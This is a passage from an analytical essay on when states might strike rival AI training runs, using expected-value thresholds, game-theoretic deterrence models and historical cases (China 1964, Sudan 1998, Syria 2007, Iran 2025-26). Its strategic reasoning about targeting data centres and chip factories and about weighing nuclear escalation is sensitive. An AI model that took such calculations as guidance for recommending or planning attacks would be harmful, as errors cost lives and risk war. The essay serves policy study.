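The flagged run's 22% probability of being dangerous is just above the threshold in the first row and well below the threshold in the second. Two independent flags would put it above both. In the third row, a strike is so unlikely to work that it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain.

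The fourth row might describe the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to a missile attack. Sabotage does much less harm, so it is worth attempting on weaker evidence. At a threshold of 2%, the state in the example would sabotage every run it flagged, and 78% of those runs would be harmless. Each attack might look sensible on its own, but the rival would respond to all of them together, so the policy would do more harm than adding up 0.1 for each attack suggests.

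The calculation compares a strike only with doing nothing. A government should also compare it with other options, such as more spying, negotiation or better defences. The calculation also includes only the striking state's interests, and a strike that serves those interests may still be illegal or immoral.

### When a strike could start a nuclear war

The leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so K has to include the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war. Write r for that chance, W for the loss from the war and k for all the other costs:

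K = k + rW

If k = 1, q = 0.5 and D = 10 as before, and nuclear war would be exactly as bad as the danger from AI (W = 10), a 5% chance of war raises the threshold from 20% to 30%. A 20% chance raises it to 60%, and with a 40% chance, no amount of evidence would justify the strike. The flagged run cleared the original threshold so narrowly that a 1% chance of war is enough to reverse the decision.

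Even if a strike had no other downsides, it would make sense only if the chance of averting a real danger, p × q, was greater than the chance of starting the war. For the flagged run, p × q is about 11%.

Nobody can measure r with any confidence, but Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a related probability in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the chance that MAIM works roughly as proposed. He imagines the United States leading in AI and China trying to stop it. He gives a 70% probability that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance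 that MAIM works.

The last of these judgements matters most for K. It implies a 40% chance that the United States would not back down, although that includes cases in which it kept building in bunkers. Delaney does not estimate how likely nuclear war would be or how much harm it would do. He says that avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear winter would be bad enough and MAIM made one likely enough. But he thinks forcing a slowdown could be worth some risk of war if there were almost no hope of making superintelligence safe without a long pause. People who agree about the intelligence may therefore still disagree about whether to strike, because they disagree about which catastrophe is worse.

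### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if this were a certainty. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine" in his 2006 book of that name.

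The Bush administration took a similar attitude towards hostile states. *Precaution Against Terrorism*, by Stern and Wiener, describes how the administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for attacks on potential enemies before a threat was imminent, even when their capacities and intentions were uncertain. The strategy also shifted the burden of proof onto "rogue" states, a burden Iraq could not easily have met because its records were poor.

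The doctrine is appealing because it is right that a government should not wait until a disaster is more likely than not before acting. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack easily justifies a limited response, such as questioning two scientists or watching a laboratory. With q = 0.5, the threshold for a strike falls to 1% when D is 200 times K, and someone who fears human extinction will think D is much larger than 200 times K.

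But treating a 1% chance as a certainty means ignoring p, which an intelligence service exists largely to estimate. In the invented example, a run that the service did *not* flag would still be about 1.2% likely to be dangerous, because the service misses a fifth of the dangerous ones. A state that applied the one percent doctrine would therefore strike even unflagged runs. Analysts also can't reliably tell a 1% danger from one of 0.1% or 3%, so in practice almost any suspicion would be enough to trigger a strike.

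The doctrine also contradicts itself when applied consistently. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the government would have to treat that war as certain too. A rival that followed the same doctrine and saw a 1% chance of being attacked would have to attack first.

A government that believes the stakes are unlimited still has to ask whether a strike would reduce the total risk. Losing humanity's entire future may be worse than any war, which would make D nearly unlimited, but the threshold does not fall close to zero if a strike could also make that disaster more likely. The rival might restart its project in a hurry, with less attention to safety, or the attacker might rush its own. If the strike has a chance s of causing a loss of size D in this way, then K is at least sD and the threshold is at least s/q, which does not depend on D. With s = 5% and q = 0.5, p would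 have to exceed 10% however terrible the disaster was.

### How long destroyed computing would delay a rival

A strike on a data centre destroys chips, and the rival can buy or make more. q therefore depends on how long the rival takes to recover and what happens in the meantime.

Recent modelling of attacks on American and Chinese computing suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. It starts with forecasts of how many chips each country will have and how quickly algorithms will improve, then removes some of the chips and works out how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. The results depend heavily on what the attacker destroys:

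| Target | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing computing | Very little delay, because new chips soon outnumber those lost |
| The main chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Little more delay at the peak, but the attack stays useful for longer |
| Both, followed by repeated attacks on new data centres | The longest delay, at the price of a continuing war |

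The first result follows from how fast the industry is growing. If a country adds more computing power each year than the year before, today's chips will soon be a small part of its total. An attack in the last year before superintelligence did not delay it by more than three years in any of the scenarios.

The country under attack could also respond by seizing its remaining chips. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving computing power to its leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of attacking data centres and factories together. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

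These estimates depend on a long chain of forecasts, and they assume that the country would keep racing whatever the cost. Private investors might instead stop building data centres that an enemy could bomb, which would lengthen the delay. But assuming a determined rival seems fair, because a less determined one would be easier to deter without a strike. The model also covers only computing. Killing researchers or corrupting software might have different effects, and nobody has comparable estimates of them.

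A delay averts the danger only if someone makes use of it. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of delaying the rival by two years, and there is a 25% chance that in those two years governments reach an agreement or researchers learn to make such systems safe. Then q is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, and with K = 1 and D = 10 the threshold is 50%. A government that considered only the chance of causing the delay would use q = 0.8 and get a threshold of 12.5%.

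Even 25% may be optimistic, since countries rarely negotiate well with a government that has just bombed them. The rival would probably move its next project to a hardened site under military control, where outsiders could learn less about it and a second strike would be harder. But a government that simply wanted two more years of independence would value the delay itself, so its threshold for striking would be lower.

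K also depends on the number of targets, which the same modelling conservatively puts at several dozen, spread across the rival's mainland and its suppliers. China would find such an attack harder than the United States would, since it would have more targets to destroy and fewer forces able to reach them. It would also damage its own chip supply by attacking the factories in Taiwan, which it depends on. An attack on several dozen targets would be very hard to present as a limited action against one dangerous run.

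### Waiting for better evidence

A state that isn't sure can wait for another report. For the flagged run, with p = 22%, K = 1, D = 10 and q = 0.5, striking now has an expected net benefit of about 0.1, because pqD is 1.1 and the strike costs 1.

Suppose the government waits for a second, independent report instead. There is a 29% chance that this report will also flag the run. If it does, the probability of danger rises to 60%, and a strike has an expected benefit of about 2. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 6% and the government leaves the run alone. The expected benefit of waiting is therefore 0.29 × 2, or nearly 0.6. This is about six times the expected benefit of striking at once, mostly because the government avoids attacking harmless runs.

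This assumes that a later strike would work as well as an early one. While the government waits, the rival may finish the model, copy the weights to other sites or install enough chips that losing a few buildings hardly matters. In this example, waiting remains the better choice as long as q doesn't fall below about 22%, so one good report is worth waiting for even if the strike loses more than half of its effectiveness, provided the report does more than repeat the first.

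The best time to attack an AI program comes long before the best time to judge its danger, and more careful analysis would not change that. Chip factories are the most valuable targets years before anyone has a dangerous model, when the probability of danger is mostly guesswork. By the time tests show what a model can do, its owner has already installed most of the chips they need.

A government may also have no clear point at which to stop waiting. Delaney points out that a developer could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to call for an attack. The government might then keep asking for one more report until it was too late.

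Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty makes states more or less likely to fight. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states estimate future changes in power from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates. These states fight less than those in standard models, which assume that everyone can see the change coming. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, gives arguments on both sides for AI in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Doubt about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't see clearly. In the threshold calculation, doubt discourages a strike if it lowers p and encourages one if it makes leaders imagine a larger D.

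### When the rival can respond

The risk of a strike can itself change p, which we have so far treated as a fact about the run that analysts try to discover. A rival will take that risk into account when it decides whether to start a dangerous project. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, is useful for analyzing this choice.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that can make itself much more powerful by investing in weapons. If its adversary can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows that the adversary would attack before the weapons were ready. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to finish the weapons in secret. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Some of these preventive wars will be mistakes, as Debs and Monteiro argue the invasion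 of Iraq was. Oddly, they also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that was not building weapons.

A much simpler game than theirs shows how this can happen. In it, the adversary has no intelligence, and the rival would build if it were sure of being left alone but not if it were sure of being struck. If the rival always built, the adversary would always strike, so the rival would stop building. If it never built, the adversary would never strike, and the rival would start to build. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the rival builds just often enough to make the adversary indifferent between striking and holding back, so p equals K/(qD). With K = 1 and D = 10, when q is 0.2 the rival builds half the time, and half of all strikes hit a harmless run. When q is 0.5, the more effective strike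 deters more projects, so the rival builds only 20% of the time and 80% of strikes hit a harmless run. A rival that expects to be struck even when it complies also has less reason to comply.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds inspections. In its game, one nation wants a nuclear bomb and its enemy has an imperfect intelligence system. The first nation can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but doing so may harm it a little or a lot, and only that nation knows which. If it refuses, the enemy decides whether to attack.

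They find that an enemy with less accurate intelligence is more eager to attack than one with highly accurate intelligence. An intuitive explanation is that when intelligence is poor, a nation has a better chance of building a bomb in secret, and its enemy can put less trust in a report that there is no bomb.

In their equilibrium, the enemy can therefore attack a nation that has no bomb and refuses inspection for its own reasons, even when the enemy's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. Something similar could happen with AI if a company training an ordinary commercial model refused inspection to protect its trade secrets. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, get the same result in a game where the suspected nation may even want to be attacked, because an attack would win it support at home and abroad.

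More accurate intelligence does not always help, though. *Intelligence on Weapons*, an unfinished draft by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2016), analyses a different game in which the enemy demands inspection only after its intelligence service has flagged the suspect. If the prior chance of guilt is 5%, a flag from a service that is right 80% of the time raises it to about 17%, while a flag from one that is right 99% of the time raises it to 84%. A government with the better service receives far fewer false alarms but is much more likely to act on each one. If inspection is too humiliating for the suspect to accept, and the enemy is unwilling to offer a large enough reward for accepting it, the enemy will attack an innocent suspect that has been flagged.

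Jelnov and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of the 2003 war. They correctly note that Saddam Hussein had reasons to hide that he had no weapons. But the explanation works best when intelligence is accurate, and in 2003 it was terrible. Their 2017 game fits the bad intelligence better. In both games, however, a state that lets inspectors in avoids an attack, whereas Iraq let them in four months before the invasion. Neither game includes a government that doubts the inspectors or has already decided on war.

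*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a race to AGI and concludes that both would sabotage each other, even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the race less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI, can make cooperation possible again. The result therefore depends on how much each government fears an accident compared with losing the race, which models of this kind assume rather than measure.

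### Which beliefs would make an attack on an AI project more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine three scenarios for how a race to AGI could lead to preventive war. Their analysis is political rather than mathematical, and they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

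They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In passages quoted by the newsletter Import AI, they name four things that affect the risk of an attack: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to D, q and K. The fourth also affects K, because a leader who expects a war anyway will count only the cost of having it sooner.

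The risk is highest, in their view, if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will stay ahead. These are beliefs about AI in general, and a leader could hold all of them without knowing anything about a particular data centre. Like the base rate, they may influence the decision more than the latest intelligence report does.

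Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Advocates of MAIM usually picture the opposite, a state that is behind attacking the leader. One plausible reason a state with AGI would be more likely to attack is that it would no longer have to guess whether the technology worked or how powerful it was. It might also be able to use its AI to make an attack cheaper and more effective. A state that was behind would have to accept the risk of war while still guessing at p and D.

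This research leads Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to wonder in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025) whether people who work on AI policy should tell officials how powerful AI may become, if officials who believe it are more likely to start a war. The worry is fair, but it applies mainly to officials who hear only about the stakes. An official who also learned how quickly a rival could replace its chips would have a better estimate of q and might be less inclined to attack.

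## How leaders have acted on doubtful weapons intelligence

Leaders deciding whether to attack a foreign weapons project have had photographs, a few informants and analysts who disagreed, but never probabilities as precise as those in the examples above. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but did not. In 1998 it destroyed a factory in Sudan that it suspected of helping to make chemical weapons. In 2007 it declined to bomb a reactor in Syria, and Israel bombed it instead. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together in 2025 and 2026.

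### China, 1963 and 1964

American officials understood well that China wanted nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. They did not know how close China was to having one.

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to show that his administration took steps towards preventing it. In July 1963 Kennedy told an envoy to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials then discussed a commando raid with Taiwan. Kennedy wondered whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far inland without being shot down. By December, after Kennedy's assassination,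 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan to bomb the nuclear sites with conventional weapons. It needed a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main argument for restraint. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because American forces could strike China but Chinese forces could not strike the United States. Six months later he examined the options for an attack and warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and that destroying the known ones would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.

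The intelligence was improving. The Office of the Historian's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) reproduces a joint estimate in which analysts concluded, mainly from new photographs, that China's programme was more ambitious than they had thought. A country can get the explosive material for a bomb by enriching uranium, or by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel. Analysts had wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium, as other nuclear powers had done. When a spy plane photographed a uranium-processing plant at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium reactor, they mistook it for a plutonium reactor. They also knew about an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but American officials thought the building had room for less than half the equipment it would need.

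By August 1964, satellite photographs had convinced analysts that China was building a nuclear test site at Lop Nur that could be ready in about two months. But in the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), they judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year. They thought the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963 and that China would need at least 18 months from then to have a bomb ready. Unless China had another source of fissile material, the earliest date was therefore mid-1965. They admitted it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no bomb to test, but noted that other parts of the Chinese programme had also progressed unevenly. They wrote that the evidence did not permit "a very confident estimate".

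On 15 September the senior advisers of the new president, Lyndon Johnson, agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack it unprovoked and alone. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, or a strike if war broke out for other reasons. Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that his government was still not interested in joint action.

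On 15 October CIA scientists revised their view and reported that a test could come at any time, and probably would within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb the next day. Debris that American aircraft collected from the cloud showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, which the Lanzhou plant had been producing since January.

Analysts had therefore been wrong about the material, the plant and the date. A raid on Baotou in the summer of 1964 would have hit the site they considered most important, but might not have prevented the October test. Even after the test, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* warned of "serious gaps" in what analysts knew.

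These mistakes probably made little difference to the decision. The president wanted to avoid war with China, which he feared his Vietnam policy might also cause, and he was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace. If he had read the summaries of Robert Johnson's work, he also had reason to think that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

Burr and Richelson think an attack on China's nuclear programme would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. That is too confident a judgement about an attack that never happened, but the evidence favours restraint, because China did not become the reckless nuclear power Kennedy had feared. Restraint may still have encouraged other countries to seek nuclear weapons. George Rathjens, an American arms control official, complained in 1964 that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to this danger. India, which had lost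 a border war with China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### Sudan, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. American officials said the factory had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of the nerve agent VX.

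Their physical evidence was a single soil sample. An agent working for the CIA had collected it near the factory, and a laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Officials said EMPTA had no commercial use, but some outside chemists thought it might have one, or that a laboratory could confuse it with traces of a pesticide. The link to bin Laden was indirect. He had invested in Sudan while living there, and officials believed some of his money had gone into its military industries. They did not know that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory a few months earlier. Some also did not know that it made ordinary medicines, though it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of them.

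State Department analysts doubted the case against Al-Shifa. President Clinton took another Sudanese target, a tannery, off the list because he saw little point in killing bystanders for so small a gain, but he left Al-Shifa on it. According to the 9/11 Commission, his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what the government would say if it spared the factory and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. His reasoning was close to the one percent doctrine, which Cheney stated three years later.

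A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. The American government had frozen Idris's bank accounts, and in 1999 it released them rather than defend the freeze in court. Clinton and his advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, but the commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The attack was probably a response to a false alarm, although nobody has proved it.

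The missiles reportedly killed one person at the site, and the loss of medicines may have killed many more. The man who was then Germany's ambassador to Sudan later guessed that it killed tens of thousands, but no good data support that figure.

### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from inside a building at Al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. They showed what looked like a copy of the reactor that had made plutonium for North Korea's bombs. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel.

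When intelligence officials briefed reporters the following year, they said they believed the reactor was for weapons, since it had no power lines and was a poor design for research. They still called their confidence low, because they had reached this conclusion mostly by process of elimination and had little direct evidence of work on a bomb.

George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies were prepared to call Syria's reactor part of a weapons programme. After Iraq, he had good reason to insist on that. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Dick Cheney argued for an American strike but, by his own account, nobody else in the meeting agreed.

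Israel bombed the Syrian reactor building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor began operating, when an attack would not yet spread radioactive material. Israel said nothing in public, hoping President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to respond if he could pretend little had happened. Syria did not retaliate. It cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site.

In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Nobody has found a separation plant, so the question that decided Bush's choice is still open. Islamic State, the jihadist group, later controlled that part of Syria, so the attack also had a benefit that nobody could have counted on in 2007.

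### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had much more of what a bomb requires than Syria did, and inspectors had measured it. Before the attacks it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons use. The IAEA thought this could be enough for about ten bombs. Analysts were mainly unsure whether Iran's leaders would decide to build them.

In a September 2024 assessment, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, American intelligence agencies wrote that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon but had put itself in a better position to do so. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was still not building a weapon. She also called its enriched uranium stockpile "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons", as quoted by NDTV.

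Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. When a reporter that month reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a bomb. Both could have been right, since a country can be close to a bomb without having decided to build one. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce one within weeks or months if it chose to. Trump acted on that capability despite his agencies' reassurance about Iran's intentions.

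The strikes did great damage, but officials disagreed about how much delay they had caused. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in an early assessment that leaked, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Before them, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Afterwards, Iran kept the agency's inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before Israel attacked, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day of the attack. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*, relays a Reuters report that inspectors have still never seen the plant and do not know exactly where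 it is.

By 27 February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes satellite pictures of vehicles entering and leaving the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before without reaching a deal.

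On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump cited an "imminent threat" and, according to Asianet Newsable, claimed Iran was only weeks from a nuclear weapon.

His own intelligence chief, Gabbard, gave a different account in a written statement to the Senate on 18 March. It said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (quoted in Time by Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left this out when she spoke, telling the senators instead that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to restore enrichment (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*, when a senator pressed her about the omission, she said she had not had time to read everything, but she did not dispute the written version.

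The written statement badly weakens the claim that a nuclear threat was imminent, but does not fully refute it. Iran might still have had its 60% enriched uranium, which a small hidden plant could enrich further. Nobody outside Iran could rule this out, partly because the first attack had ended most inspections.

The second attack has not settled the matter either. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not find the 440.9 kilograms or rule out that Iran had diverted them, and the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. There is still no clear public evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb before June 2025.

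The war continued after the heaviest fighting ended in April. In early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and attacks on ships around the Strait of Hormuz were keeping oil prices more than 30% above their pre-war level. Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

### What decided these cases

| Case | What analysts were confident of | What they doubted | Decision | What emerged |
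|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | It wanted a bomb | When it could test one | No strike | It tested earlier than they expected, with uranium |
| Sudan | Soil near the factory contained EMPTA | Whether the factory was involved in making VX, and its links to bin Laden | American strike | No independent evidence of VX |
| Syria | The building was a reactor | Whether there was a weapons programme | The United States declined, Israel struck | It was very likely a reactor, but no separation plant has appeared |
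| Iran | It had enough enriched uranium for several bombs | Whether its leaders would decide to build them | Israeli and American strikes | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |

Only Bush, over Syria, clearly based his decision on how confident his agencies said they were. Clinton attacked on evidence that some of his analysts doubted, and Trump attacked despite his agencies' judgement. Lyndon Johnson was cautious, which fitted his analysts' low confidence, but he would probably have been just as cautious if they had predicted the date correctly.

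Israel had much the same evidence about Al-Kibar as the United States and made the opposite choice. Syria was Israel's neighbour and enemy, so a Syrian bomb would have been a far greater threat to Israel than to the United States. Israel's D in the threshold calculation was therefore larger, and Israel could reasonably act on a lower probability.

The target's ability to retaliate explains some of the pattern. Sudan could do almost nothing to the United States. Syria was much weaker than Israel, and by June 2025 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its main ally, Hezbollah. China could have attacked Taiwan or American bases, and its soldiers had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier. But a weak target was not enough to persuade Bush, who refused to strike Syria although it could have done the United States little direct harm.

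Leaders can also misjudge retaliation. Iran responded to the American strikes of June 2025 with a single missile attack on a base in Qatar, and gave advance warning. That may have made a second attack seem low-risk, but Iran responded to the second by hitting shipping and data centres in the Gulf.

The main doubt differed in each case. In Sudan it was whether a weapons project existed at all, and in Syria it was what the reactor was for. With Iran, purpose and timing were hard to separate, because a government with that much enriched uranium could decide to build a bomb, and foreign spies might not notice in time. With China, the main question was how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, which could not be determined from photographs.

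These four cases are useful to compare because they are well documented and ended differently, but they are not typical and cannot establish a general rule. Adding Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, or the American decision not to bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994, would change the tally. Nobody can count the suspicions that leaders dismissed before anyone drew up a plan. None of the four targets had nuclear weapons at the time, so the cases are a particularly poor guide to whether the United States or China would attack the other over AI.

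### Reactors and training runs

Analysts of nuclear programmes have an advantage that analysts of AI lack, because physics limits the ways to make a bomb. A country that chooses plutonium has to build a reactor, run it for months, separate the plutonium in another plant and then turn it into a weapon. Each step needs particular equipment, and experts know roughly how much fissile material a bomb takes. This knowledge helped American analysts work out what was missing at Al-Kibar, and let the IAEA estimate how many bombs Iran could make from its uranium stockpile.

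A training run has no comparable path. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and a developer does not need to construct a second building before using the model for harm. An intelligence service might have high confidence that a rival was carrying out a very large run but low confidence that the resulting model would be dangerous. Bush received similar advice, but his analysts could name a physical installation that would have changed their minds. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would be test results or internal messages.

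In 1964, analysts knew there were only two ways to obtain the material for a bomb, yet they assumed the wrong one, even though their photographs showed the plant used for the other. An AI developer has more than two ways to reach a dangerous ability.

In some respects a data centre is more like Al-Shifa than Al-Kibar. A medicine factory and a building full of AI chips each have an obvious innocent use, while a reactor of Al-Kibar's design with no power lines has few. The case against either a factory or a data centre depends on small pieces of evidence, such as a trace in the soil or a line in a stolen document, and one mistaken sample or invented message could invalidate it.

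A finished model, by contrast, is more like Iran's enriched uranium, because both are valuable products of large plants and their owners can move them. A few vehicles could carry all 440 kilograms of the uranium. A government that bombed the data centre after the run might lose track of the model, as inspectors lost track of the uranium. Because a developer can also copy a model's weights, the government would not know how many copies to look for.

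## Why doubtful evidence makes a threat less credible

The leaders in those cases were deciding whether to attack, but a state under threat has to decide whether to go ahead with the project its rival objects to. Poor intelligence weakens the threatened state's belief that the rival will carry out the threat if it doesn't comply, which strategists call credibility. It also weakens the state's belief that the rival will leave it alone if it does comply, which they call assurance.

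A government tempted to start a dangerous training run might doubt that its rival would notice. It might expect the rival to notice, but not to attack a nuclear power on evidence that the rival's own experts disputed. Or it might suspect that it would gain little by holding back, because the rival would attack anyway.

### The threatened state's calculation

Suppose a government can carry out either a dangerous run or a harmless one, and a rival has threatened to strike dangerous runs. Five quantities matter:

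- G is what the government gains by choosing the dangerous run.
- L is what it loses if the rival strikes.
- h is the chance that the rival's intelligence service flags a dangerous run.
- f is the chance that the service flags a harmless run.
- a is the chance that the rival acts on a flag.

The dangerous run is worth G − ahL to the government. The harmless run is worth −afL, because a false alarm can also bring a strike. The threat therefore deters if

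a(h − f)L > G

All five are the threatened government's own estimates, so excellent satellites add nothing to deterrence if that government thinks they detect little. But a state that proves how much it can detect may also show its rival what to hide.

The invented intelligence service used earlier flagged 80% of dangerous runs and 15% of harmless ones. If its government acts on 30% of flags, L has to be about five times G. The other rows change one or more of the numbers:

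| Situation | h | f | a | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 5G |
| More false alarms | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11G |
| The developer hides better | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 9.5G |
| The rival is more willing to act | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.6G |
| The rival strikes on the slightest suspicion | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 20G |

In the second row the service catches just as many dangerous runs as before, but the threat is less than half as effective. In the last row the rival is certain to act and almost never misses a dangerous run. Its threat is still the weakest in the table, because a government that expects a strike either way has little reason to choose the harmless run.

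*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives a more general version of this condition, using a model mainly about cyberattacks. A defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked, if anyone did, and decides whether to retaliate. Each potential attacker compares the gain from attacking with the resulting increase in the chance of retaliation. With one attacker, one kind of alarm and L set to 1, that increase is a(h − f). The model fits MAIM imperfectly because its defender responds to an attack that has already happened.

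In their model, the defender also chooses a. It gains from punishing a guilty attacker and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it acts only when it is sure enough of the attacker's guilt. Fewer false alarms therefore help both by widening the gap between h and f and by making each alarm more convincing, which makes the defender more willing to act. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence.

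Some improvements in intelligence weaken deterrence. In one example, the United States is willing to retaliate for attacks from North Korean servers. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but finds it in just a third of the attacks it detects. When the code is missing, American officials hesitate to retaliate, and North Korea knows they will hesitate. With the example's numbers, the chance of a North Korean attack rises from a quarter to a third.

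George W. Bush's decision on Syria followed a similar pattern. He gave more weight to the missing separation plant than to his analysts' confidence that the building was a reactor. If a government came to expect intercepted messages as proof of an intelligence recursion, a rival that kept its messages secure might run one even in a data centre that everybody was watching.

Baliga and colleagues also find that the defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. The best policy may call for more retaliation in some cases but less after a very ambiguous signal. The inequality suggests why. Striking in response to an alarm does nothing to deter dangerous runs if harmless runs set it off just as often.

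### Whether a rival would strike a nuclear power

A nuclear-armed developer has good reason to think that a is low. In his chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that a nuclear state can answer any coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, if it cares enough about what is at stake. He is writing mainly about what a state could extort once it had AGI, but the argument applies at least as well to a state trying to stop a rival from getting it.

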